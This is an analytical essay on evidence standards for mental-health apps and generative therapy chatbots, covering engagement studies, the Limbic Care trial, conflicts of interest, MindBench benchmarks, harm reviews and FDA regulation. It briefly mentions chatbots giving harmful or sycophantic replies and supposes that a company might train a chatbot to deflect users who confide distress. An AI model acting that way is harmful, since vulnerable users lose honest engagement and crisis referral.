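Most people who download an app have no research team reminding them to use it. To study these users, Baumel, Muench and colleagues (2019), in *Objective User Engagement With Mental Health Apps*, used data from a commercial panel that records app use anonymously. The data covered 93 Android apps with at least 10,000 installs each, from August 2017 to July 2018. On a typical day, a median of 4.0% of the people who had an app installed opened it.

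The panel also had data on new users for 59 of the apps. The median share who opened the app was 69.4% the next day, 3.9% on day 15 and 3.3% on day 30. Each figure counts only people who opened the app on that day, so someone who used it every Sunday would usually be missing. Installing a free app takes little commitment, and some people may have stopped because they had got what they needed. Breathing-exercise apps had a median of 0.0% on day 30, and Baumel and colleagues suggest that people may stop opening such an app once they have learned the exercise.

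Even so, these numbers make it hard to generalize from trials to everyday app use. Two of the 93 apps, Woebot and Wysa, used chatbots, and their pattern of use was not unusual. The data are now more than eight years old and predate generative chatbots.

In *Clinical Use of Mental Health Digital Therapeutics*, Ridout, Ridout and colleagues (2024) studied Kaiser Permanente Northern California, a health system with about 4.6 million members that offered Calm, Headspace, myStrength and other apps for free. Of the 335,250 adults who had a mental-health appointment between May 2020 and December 2021, 53,546 (16%) received a recommendation for an app from a doctor or therapist within 30 days. The true share may be higher, because the researchers searched written records and would have missed recommendations made only in conversation.

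They also surveyed clinicians, and 211 of about 2,500 replied. Among those who recommended apps, 64% said they later asked patients whether the app had helped. Only 38% recommended particular modules.

Torous and Cipriani say this rollout "reached over one-third of a million patients" and had low clinician adoption and low patient engagement. The study supports the claim about clinician adoption. But a third of a million is the number of patients who had appointments, and most of them never got a recommendation. Ridout and colleagues did not measure whether patients used the apps, so their data can't show that engagement was low.

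### Whether generative chatbots hold people's attention

In a review published in *World Psychiatry* in June 2025, Torous, Linardon and Goldberg wrote that engagement problems hampered all digital mental-health tools. By December, Torous and Cipriani were more hopeful about AI. They wrote that it had already succeeded in real-world adoption, where apps and virtual reality had lagged, because many patients seemed to be turning to chatbots that nobody had designed or marketed for emotional support. They added that much about patients' engagement remained unknown. Using a chatbot occasionally for support is also different from working through a course of treatment with one.

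A trial published a month later tested the second kind of use. McFadyen, Habicht and colleagues (2026), in *Increasing engagement with cognitive-behavioral therapy (CBT) using generative AI*, recruited 540 American adults with raised anxiety or depression scores who were not in therapy. They randomly assigned 322 to Limbic Care, an app with a generative chatbot, and 218 to a digital workbook, for six weeks. Both covered the same CBT material, but the app turned the exercises into conversations. It also offered open-ended chat and "guided sessions" that explored a problem and then suggested an exercise. The researchers encouraged participants to use their assigned materials four times a week but paid them only for completing surveys.

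The analysis left out nine people in the workbook group who had seen both products. The table gives averages for the rest. The anxiety scale, the GAD-7, runs from 0 to 21.

| Outcome | Generative app | Workbook |
|---|---|---|
| Times opened over six weeks | 9.6 | 3.9 |
| Minutes of use over six weeks | 60.7 | 15.9 |
| Minutes of use in week six | 5.2 | 0.5 |
| Fall in depression score (PHQ-9) | 2.67 | 2.68 |
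| Fall in anxiety score (GAD-7) | 2.46 | 3.13 |

People spent 3.8 times as long with the app, but their symptoms improved no more. The trial's confidence intervals exclude a difference of one point or more on either scale over six weeks, so the result does not just reflect a lack of statistical power. Sleep and daily functioning did not differ either. Dropout is unlikely to explain the result, since 83% of each group completed the final survey, although the people who left could still have differed between the groups.

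The gap in use may be smaller than it looks. About 10% of the workbook group printed the workbook, and the researchers couldn't track how those people used the printed copies. Talking through an exercise also takes longer than reading it, so the app group's extra minutes may not mean they got more therapy. Use of the app was still low, at an hour in total and fewer than 10 of the 24 sessions the researchers had encouraged.

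Within both groups, people who used their materials more did improve faster. McFadyen and colleagues take this as a sign that the materials helped, while noting that it is only a correlation. People with more energy or motivation may both read more and recover faster. In the randomised comparison, which avoids that problem, the extra use brought no extra benefit. McFadyen and colleagues also found that people who chose the guided sessions improved more in anxiety and daily functioning, but a trial would have to assign the sessions at random to test whether they caused the improvement.

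Without an untreated group, the trial can't show whether either product worked. The researchers argue that waitlist groups usually improve by less than the roughly 2.7 points seen in this trial, but the waitlist group in the Therabot trial improved by about as much in four weeks. The lesson for Torous's argument is that high use of a chatbot shows that people like talking to it, but is not a substitute for evidence on symptoms.

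### Who runs and pays for the trials

Researchers who test an app have often helped to make it. The 2016 review *Patient-Facing Mobile Apps to Treat High-Need, High-Cost Populations* covered 175 studies of health apps in general, and in 107 of them the authors or their employer had helped to design or build the app. Only 12 studies had funding from a for-profit company, though 82 did not state their funding. An academic who has spent years on an app has a reason to want it to work even without company money, and this applies to Dartmouth's Therabot team as well as to start-ups.

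*Methodological Challenges in Randomized Controlled Trials on Smartphone-Based Treatment in Psychiatry* covers 27 trials of smartphone treatments for psychiatric disorders and lists nine in which authors had developed the app or a similar one, or had ties to a technology company. Only 18 of the trials reported on conflicts of interest. Fourteen gave registration details and five had published a protocol. Without a registration or protocol, readers can't tell whether the researchers chose their main outcome in advance or picked the one with the best result afterwards.

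Company ties also vary in strength. In *Efficacy and Conflicts of Interest in Randomized Controlled Trials* (2022), O'Daffer, Colt and colleagues reviewed 14 trials of the meditation app Headspace. Seven declared a conflict involving the company, most commonly that it had given participants free premium access. The tie was much closer in two trials, where Headspace employees took part in the design, execution and data analysis. Only five of the 14 teams had preregistered their trials.

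The evidence that ties to a developer inflate trial results is fairly weak. Kakazu, Assis and colleagues (2025), in *Industry sponsorship bias in randomized controlled trials of digital cognitive behavioral therapy*, examined 23 papers on digital treatment for insomnia, nine of which had some link to the developer. Trials with a link tended to be of lower methodological quality, but their effects were not significantly larger. With only 28 comparisons, the analysis could easily have missed a moderate bias, and it could not include unpublished trials.

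*Digital mental health tools for use by individuals in opioid use recovery*, a review from July 2026, reports that Pear Therapeutics or a partner company funded four studies of Pear's app reSET-O, all of which found positive outcomes. In two of them, the authors declared no relevant financial interests while also listing financial partnerships. The app may be good, but four favourable studies funded by interested parties are less convincing than one favourable independent study.

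Torous and Cipriani blame both academics and industry for overenthusiasm about AI. As an industry example, they cite Microsoft's announcement that its AI models were four times better than clinicians. The announcement did not highlight that the clinicians could not use the internet or consult colleagues. They also note that AI companies are proposing their own benchmarks of success, and say the companies will need to share standard metrics and outcome data openly to gain trust. Torous has separately called for neutral public funding.

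Government agencies funded 61 of the 175 studies in the 2016 review, so developers would be overstating their role if they replied that many app trials would not happen without their money. That reply is more plausible for a commercial chatbot that outside funders have little reason to study. Kakazu and colleagues grant that company funding may be the only kind available in some areas.

A financial tie is a reason to repeat a trial, but does not by itself refute the result. Limbic, the company behind Limbic Care, is listed as an affiliation on the 2026 paper, and its therapists developed the workbook. McFadyen and colleagues acknowledge that this could have biased the comparison. A more engaging workbook from an independent publisher might have narrowed the gap in use. But they also plainly report that the app did not reduce symptoms more than the workbook did. They first planned to test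 whether the app was no worse than the workbook, then switched to testing whether it was better, which made a favourable result harder to get.

Torous has interests too. In his commentary with Cipriani, he disclosed that he is a clinical adviser to the drug company Boehringer Ingelheim on an unrelated project and that he edits the journal that published the commentary. Scimex's *Only 2/3 of people actually use the apps they activate*, a notice about the 2025 meta-analysis, lists him as a member of a Boehringer Ingelheim scientific advisory board. His team's app platform and app database also give him a professional stake in how clinicians choose and judge such tools. These interests do not weaken his case against waitlists, because anyone can check it against the published trials. His summaries of other people's studies also need to be checked against the originals, as his account of the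 Kaiser rollout shows.

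## What Torous wants shown before clinical use

### The app evaluation framework

A psychiatrist whose patient asks about an app will rarely find a good trial of that particular app. The American Psychiatric Association publishes an app evaluation framework for this situation, and Torous led its creation. A clinician works through five levels in order:

1. Access and background: who made the app, what it costs, which phones it runs on and when the developer last updated it.
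2. Privacy and safety: what data the app collects, who else receives them and whether the patient can delete them.
3. Clinical foundation: whether the content is accurate and whether any evidence shows that the app helps.
4. Usability: whether this patient will find it easy enough to keep using.
5. Therapeutic goal: whether it fits the treatment plan and lets the patient share results with the clinician.

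A clinician can reject an app at an early level without considering the later ones. If a company sells its users' data, for example, the clinician can reject its app at level 2 without asking whether it is pleasant to use. The association doesn't score apps itself, and the same app may suit one patient but not another.

Clinicians can't get most of these answers from trials. A trial estimates the average effect of one version of an app on the people who enrolled. It doesn't show whether the company changed its privacy policy last month or whether the app drains an old phone's battery. But only level 3 concerns whether the app works, so an app could pass the other four levels and do nothing for depression. A clinician can't complete level 3 unless someone has run a decent trial.

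Torous's team uses a similar approach for its public database, MINDapps.org. Dwyer, Flathers and colleagues report in *MindBenchAI* (2025) that the team answers 105 questions about each app and answers them again every six months.

### Three stages of testing

Torous's group has proposed an order for gathering evidence on chatbots. In a 2025 review in *World Psychiatry*, Hua, Siddals, Ma, Torous and others sorted 160 studies of mental-health chatbots into three stages. In bench testing, researchers check the technology itself, for instance by sending the chatbot test messages and judging its replies. In pilot feasibility testing, they see whether people accept the chatbot and keep using it. In clinical efficacy testing, they test whether symptoms improve.

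Only 16% of the studies of chatbots built on language models had reached the third stage, and 77% were still in early validation. Among studies of all types of chatbot, including older rule-based ones, 47% had reached the third stage. Hua and colleagues also found that some products marketed as "AI-powered" ran on simple scripts.

The review's 16% is a share of studies, but people now quote it as a share of chatbot interventions. SmarterArticles' blog essay *The Unproven Cure* (2026) notes that a preprint from April 2026 opens with it as the share of interventions that have had rigorous efficacy testing. If researchers published ten bench studies of one chatbot and then a trial, only 9% of the studies would be at the third stage, even though the only chatbot had been tested in a trial.

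The review's search also ended in 2024, so its 16% figure is a fair description of the field two years ago. Language-model chatbots rose to 45% of new studies that year. Trials take longer than bench studies, so a low share of trials was to be expected at that point. The Therabot trial and Zhang's meta-analysis both came out in 2025.

The three stages are incomplete as a standard for clinical use. The third covers what researchers measure but not which control group they use, so a chatbot could reach it with a waitlist trial. The standard Torous argues for elsewhere combines the stages with his 2023 typology of control groups.

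### What he asked Congress for

Torous told the House subcommittee in November 2025 that no replicated research showed these chatbots to be effective, and he said what he wanted the government to do about it.

He asked Congress to support the National Institutes of Health, especially its mental-health institute, in research that is "high-quality, neutral, and rapid". He wanted the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, including some software, to make clear to developers which tools need clearance before sale, how they will be monitored afterwards, and what evidence each step requires. He also wanted a secure way for AI companies to share data with regulators and researchers, since outsiders can't study harms on a platform without access to its data.

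Much of the testimony concerned companies that avoid regulation through their choice of words. Torous described products that promise to reduce stress but not anxiety, or to help with mood but not depression, so that they count as "wellness" products. The companies also deny in their terms and conditions that they provide any medical service. One patient showed him a chatbot's disclaimer under which users agree to ignore any medical advice it gives them.

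He left open a question that may matter more than the rest, which is whether evidence that one tool in a category is plausibly safe and effective also counts as evidence for the others. If it does, developers would not each need to run a large trial. Whether evidence of benefit carries over depends on why chatbots help. If most of the improvement comes from having a responsive conversation, evidence for one competent chatbot should apply fairly well to others, including free general ones. If it comes from a specific therapy method, each developer would have to show that its product delivers that method.

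Safety is less likely to carry over. *Toward a Living Meta-Framework for Evaluating Generative AI in Mental Health* (Golden and Aboujaoude, 2026) describes a test of five general-purpose models on crisis messages. Harmful replies were rare but unevenly spread across models and types of crisis, so one model's good record is little evidence that another is safe.

Torous also announced "A Framework for Clinical Validation of AI Therapeutic Agents", written with colleagues at Stanford and Google DeepMind and due to appear in *World Psychiatry*. He said it explores a more stringent pathway than companies now face. He didn't tell the subcommittee its steps, so a developer can't learn from his testimony what to do first or what result would be good enough.

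In *Do generative AI chatbots increase psychosis risk?*, Keshavan, Torous and Yassin (2026) propose three safeguards. Software would detect long circular conversations, self-harm and persecutory ideas, and respond by referring the person to a human or forcing a break. Chatbots would state clearly that they aren't human and would limit session length. When risk passed a set threshold, the system would hand the person over to a licensed professional. For now, they write, generative chatbots are best used by a clinician as part of a broader treatment plan.

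These ideas are sensible, but the letter cites no study showing that any of them works. A forced break might interrupt an escalating delusional conversation, or it might cut off someone in distress. By the standard Torous applies to therapy chatbots, these safeguards need testing too. The letter is also slightly more favorable to the evidence than his testimony was. It opens with the claim that a growing body of trials and meta-analyses shows generative chatbots can reduce symptoms, then adds that most of this research is of low quality and that the more clinical studies used waitlists as controls.

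### MindBench and what a benchmark measures

Torous's team tries to keep up with the models through its MindBench project. The team is building it with the National Alliance on Mental Illness, a large US patient and family organisation that Torous serves as special adviser on AI, according to Marketplace's *The promise and risks of AI for mental health support* (2026).

One half of the platform extends the app database. The team kept 48 of the 105 app questions, mostly about topics such as privacy and data retention, and added 59 about language models, such as how a system remembers earlier conversations and whether its maker discloses version changes. The answers are yes, no or a number. The platform separates the underlying model from the product built on it because each can have its own risks. It also gives models personality questionnaires to describe how agreeable they tend to be.

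The other half is a set of benchmarks, meaning standard tests with scored answers. Dwyer and colleagues take the format for these from an existing questionnaire on responding to suicidal people. In one item, a client says their thoughts are too terrible to tell anyone. One reply assures the client that the helper is a professional, trained to be objective. Experts gave it an average of −2.14 on a scale from −3 to +3. The other reply reflects the fear back by saying the client seems to imagine people would be shocked, and experts gave it an average of +2.14.

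The model rates both replies, and its score depends on how far its ratings are from the experts'. Suppose it gives the first reply +1 and the second +2. Its errors are 3.14 and 0.14, for a total of 3.28, nearly all of it from giving a positive rating to a reply that experts thought was bad. The experts disagreed much more about the first reply (standard deviation 1.07) than the second (0.38).

This measures whether a model can recognise a good reply, not whether it would write one itself, or still write one after three weeks of conversation with someone who keeps pushing it to agree. Dwyer and colleagues try to get further by asking models to explain their ratings step by step, and by adding distracting information to the cases or leaving information out. But a model's written explanation may not reflect how it reached its rating.

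Benchmarks of this kind include no real patients, so they can't measure whether anyone's depression improves. Experts' approval of a reply doesn't show that it helps either, since a reply can be tactful and correct and still leave the person no better. In *Responsible and innovative AI for mental health care* (2026), a study group from the American College of Neuropsychopharmacology warns against confusing conversational competence with clinical efficacy. One of its examples is GPT-4, now an old model, which answered 84% of a set of psychiatry exam questions correctly. Its stated confidence, however, was unrelated to whether its answers were right. The Limbic Care trial showed something similar with real people, as extra use brought no extra improvement.

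Benchmarks are most useful for ruling models out. They are cheap, and a team can repeat them whenever a company changes its model. A model that rates dangerous replies as acceptable shouldn't go into a trial. Passing qualifies a model for a trial, which is roughly the role of bench testing in the three stages.

### Counting harms

Torous has also studied the evidence of harm, which is about as weak as the evidence of benefit. Diel, Torous and colleagues (2026) screened 3,137 articles for *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* and included 119. They list 22 types of harm, from worsening suicidal thoughts to the sudden shutdown of a chatbot someone relies on.

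The 22 types come from 32 conceptual articles, which discuss what might go wrong, and the reviewers counted how many articles mentioned each type. Nine raised the danger to people with severe or high-risk conditions, and only one suggested that a chatbot might encourage people to see themselves as patients. The other 87 articles include surveys and tests of chatbot replies, but just seven concern "AI psychosis", the reported link between chatbot use and delusions. According to SmarterArticles, the reviewers concede that nobody knows how often hallucination, bias and sycophancy occur or how much they affect users.

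Trials won't settle how often chatbots cause serious harm. If a chatbot seriously harmed one user in 1,000, there would be 1,000 cases among a million users, but a trial the size of Therabot's, with 106 people offered the chatbot, would have about a 90% chance of including no case. Trials also tend to screen and supervise their participants, whereas, as Diel and colleagues point out, much of the reported harm involves people using general chatbots on their own.

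Someone has to collect reports of rare harms after a tool is released. Golden and Aboujaoude compared seven frameworks for evaluating generative mental-health tools, including their own, and found that none specified systematic surveillance of adverse events. They want a system like the international one for drug side effects, in which national centres pool reports. It would have shared definitions and thresholds for reviewing a tool again or withdrawing it.

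Reports of harm alone can't give a rate, because they leave out the people who weren't harmed. They also can't easily show cause, since people in distress are more likely to turn to a chatbot. Harm reporting therefore also needs the company data Torous has requested. In his testimony, he cited OpenAI's estimate that more than a million people a week have ChatGPT conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning. Only OpenAI can say how many of those conversations went badly, and outsiders can't currently check.

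### Whether a high bar protects patients

Woebot's closure is the obvious argument against Torous's standards. The company shut down its app in 2025, and its founder, Alison Darcy, mainly blamed the cost and difficulty of meeting the FDA's requirements. Golden and Aboujaoude report that in a nationally representative survey from late 2025, 19.2% of American adolescents and young adults had asked AI chatbots for mental-health advice, most of them without telling anyone. Someone who might once have opened Woebot can open ChatGPT, whose makers don't sell it as a treatment and so don't have to prove that it is one. On this argument, strict standards remove tools that researchers have studied and leave people with chatbots that weren't designed for mental-health care.

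Companies have an incentive to promise help with "stress" instead of depression, because they can then avoid the cost of a large sham-controlled trial and may not need a trial at all.

Woebot is a weaker example than it seems. The app had been available for about eight years without FDA authorisation, so the rules hadn't kept it from patients. Golden and Aboujaoude attribute its end partly to regulatory uncertainty and partly to a shift in taste towards generative chatbots, which made its scripts look dated. Being "better studied" is also weak evidence that it worked, since its best-known trial showed only that it did better than a link to an ebook over two weeks. Some users may have lost a safer option when it closed, but nobody has shown that Woebot was an effective treatment.

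Torous would reply that the general chatbots should be included, and his testimony began with them. He acknowledged that millions of people find some support in these tools. He asked Congress for incentives to make them safer, access to their data, and help from the Federal Trade Commission, which polices deceptive marketing and privacy violations, but he did not ask for a ban. He and Cipriani have also argued for a sliding scale, in which the need for regulation and evidence grows as language models move from wellness towards treatment.

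A sliding scale based on a product's official purpose would still miss much of the problem, because people use general chatbots for serious distress whatever the label says. Golden and Aboujaoude address this more directly by proposing basic requirements for every conversational mental-health tool, covering transparency, privacy, crisis referral and marketing claims, with further requirements that rise with risk. A tool's risk level would depend on both what the company claims and what the tool is observed to do. That seems the better rule, but a company facing heavy duties because people confide in its chatbot might train the chatbot to change the subject when they do.

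A more difficult objection is that trial results can go out of date. The version of ChatGPT that Kuta and colleagues tested was already outdated when their trial appeared. Companies often update closed models without notice, so a result may describe a system that no longer exists. The British developer ieso, writing on Behavioral Health Tech, prefers continuous evaluation. It says it tests every update of its anxiety and depression programme on simulated patients before release, and can reverse any change. The company has an interest in promoting this approach. Tests on simulated patients can expose unsafe replies, but they cannot show whether the programme relieves depression.

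Torous wants public research to be rapid, and MindBench can rerun its tests on each new model. Torous and Cipriani also argue that better technology alone won't turn wellness tools into psychiatric ones, which is a fair response to anyone who expects the next model to make trials unnecessary. But these points don't settle what a regulator should do when a company replaces the model inside a product that has passed its trial. Golden and Aboujaoude would tie each certificate to a documented version and require a new evaluation after an update. If every update required a new trial, no one could keep up. A workable rule would probably require repeating the bench tests after each update, monitoring outcomes in ordinary use, and running new trials only when what the product does changes.

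Trials can also address questions whose answers would still be useful after the tested chatbots had been retired. For example, a trial could compare two chatbots to test whether therapy exercises add anything to a supportive conversation.

Public Citizen, a US consumer-advocacy group, has asked the FDA to require two randomised trials. Torous insists on replication, which implies at least two trials, but he cares more about the comparison group than the number, and two waitlist trials would not answer his main complaint. The psychiatrist Allen Frances is more pessimistic about regulation. He writes, in the same issue of *World Psychiatry* as the letter on psychosis, that competition between companies and countries may always make it impossible. He places his limited hope in mental-health organisations speaking together.

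### Where the FDA stands

The FDA's Digital Health Advisory Committee met in November 2025 to discuss generative AI devices for mental health, including what evidence they should need before sale and what monitoring afterwards. Moen (2026), in *Is AI therapy FDA-approved?*, a tracker kept by an app company, found no new guidance and no second meeting as of 29 September 2026. The agency's list of AI-enabled devices then held 1,614 authorisations, none of them for a generative AI product that treats a mental-health condition.

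The FDA has cleared related products. Weeks after the meeting, it cleared its first device in which patients interact with a language model, a narrowly limited tool for managing insulin. In July 2026 it cleared Motivista, a prescription app for the negative symptoms of schizophrenia, such as loss of motivation, but Motivista is not a conversational AI. Developers of therapy chatbots can therefore see that a route to clearance exists, but they still can't look up which comparison group the FDA would accept or what would happen after a model update.

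US states have acted faster, and their laws differ. Illinois and Nevada prohibit AI systems from delivering therapy, and Rhode Island and Maine followed in 2026. Utah allows mental-health chatbots but requires disclosure and privacy protections, while California and New York require systems to detect crises and refer people to help. Golden and Aboujaoude note that many of these laws don't cover the general-purpose chatbots that people widely use for support.
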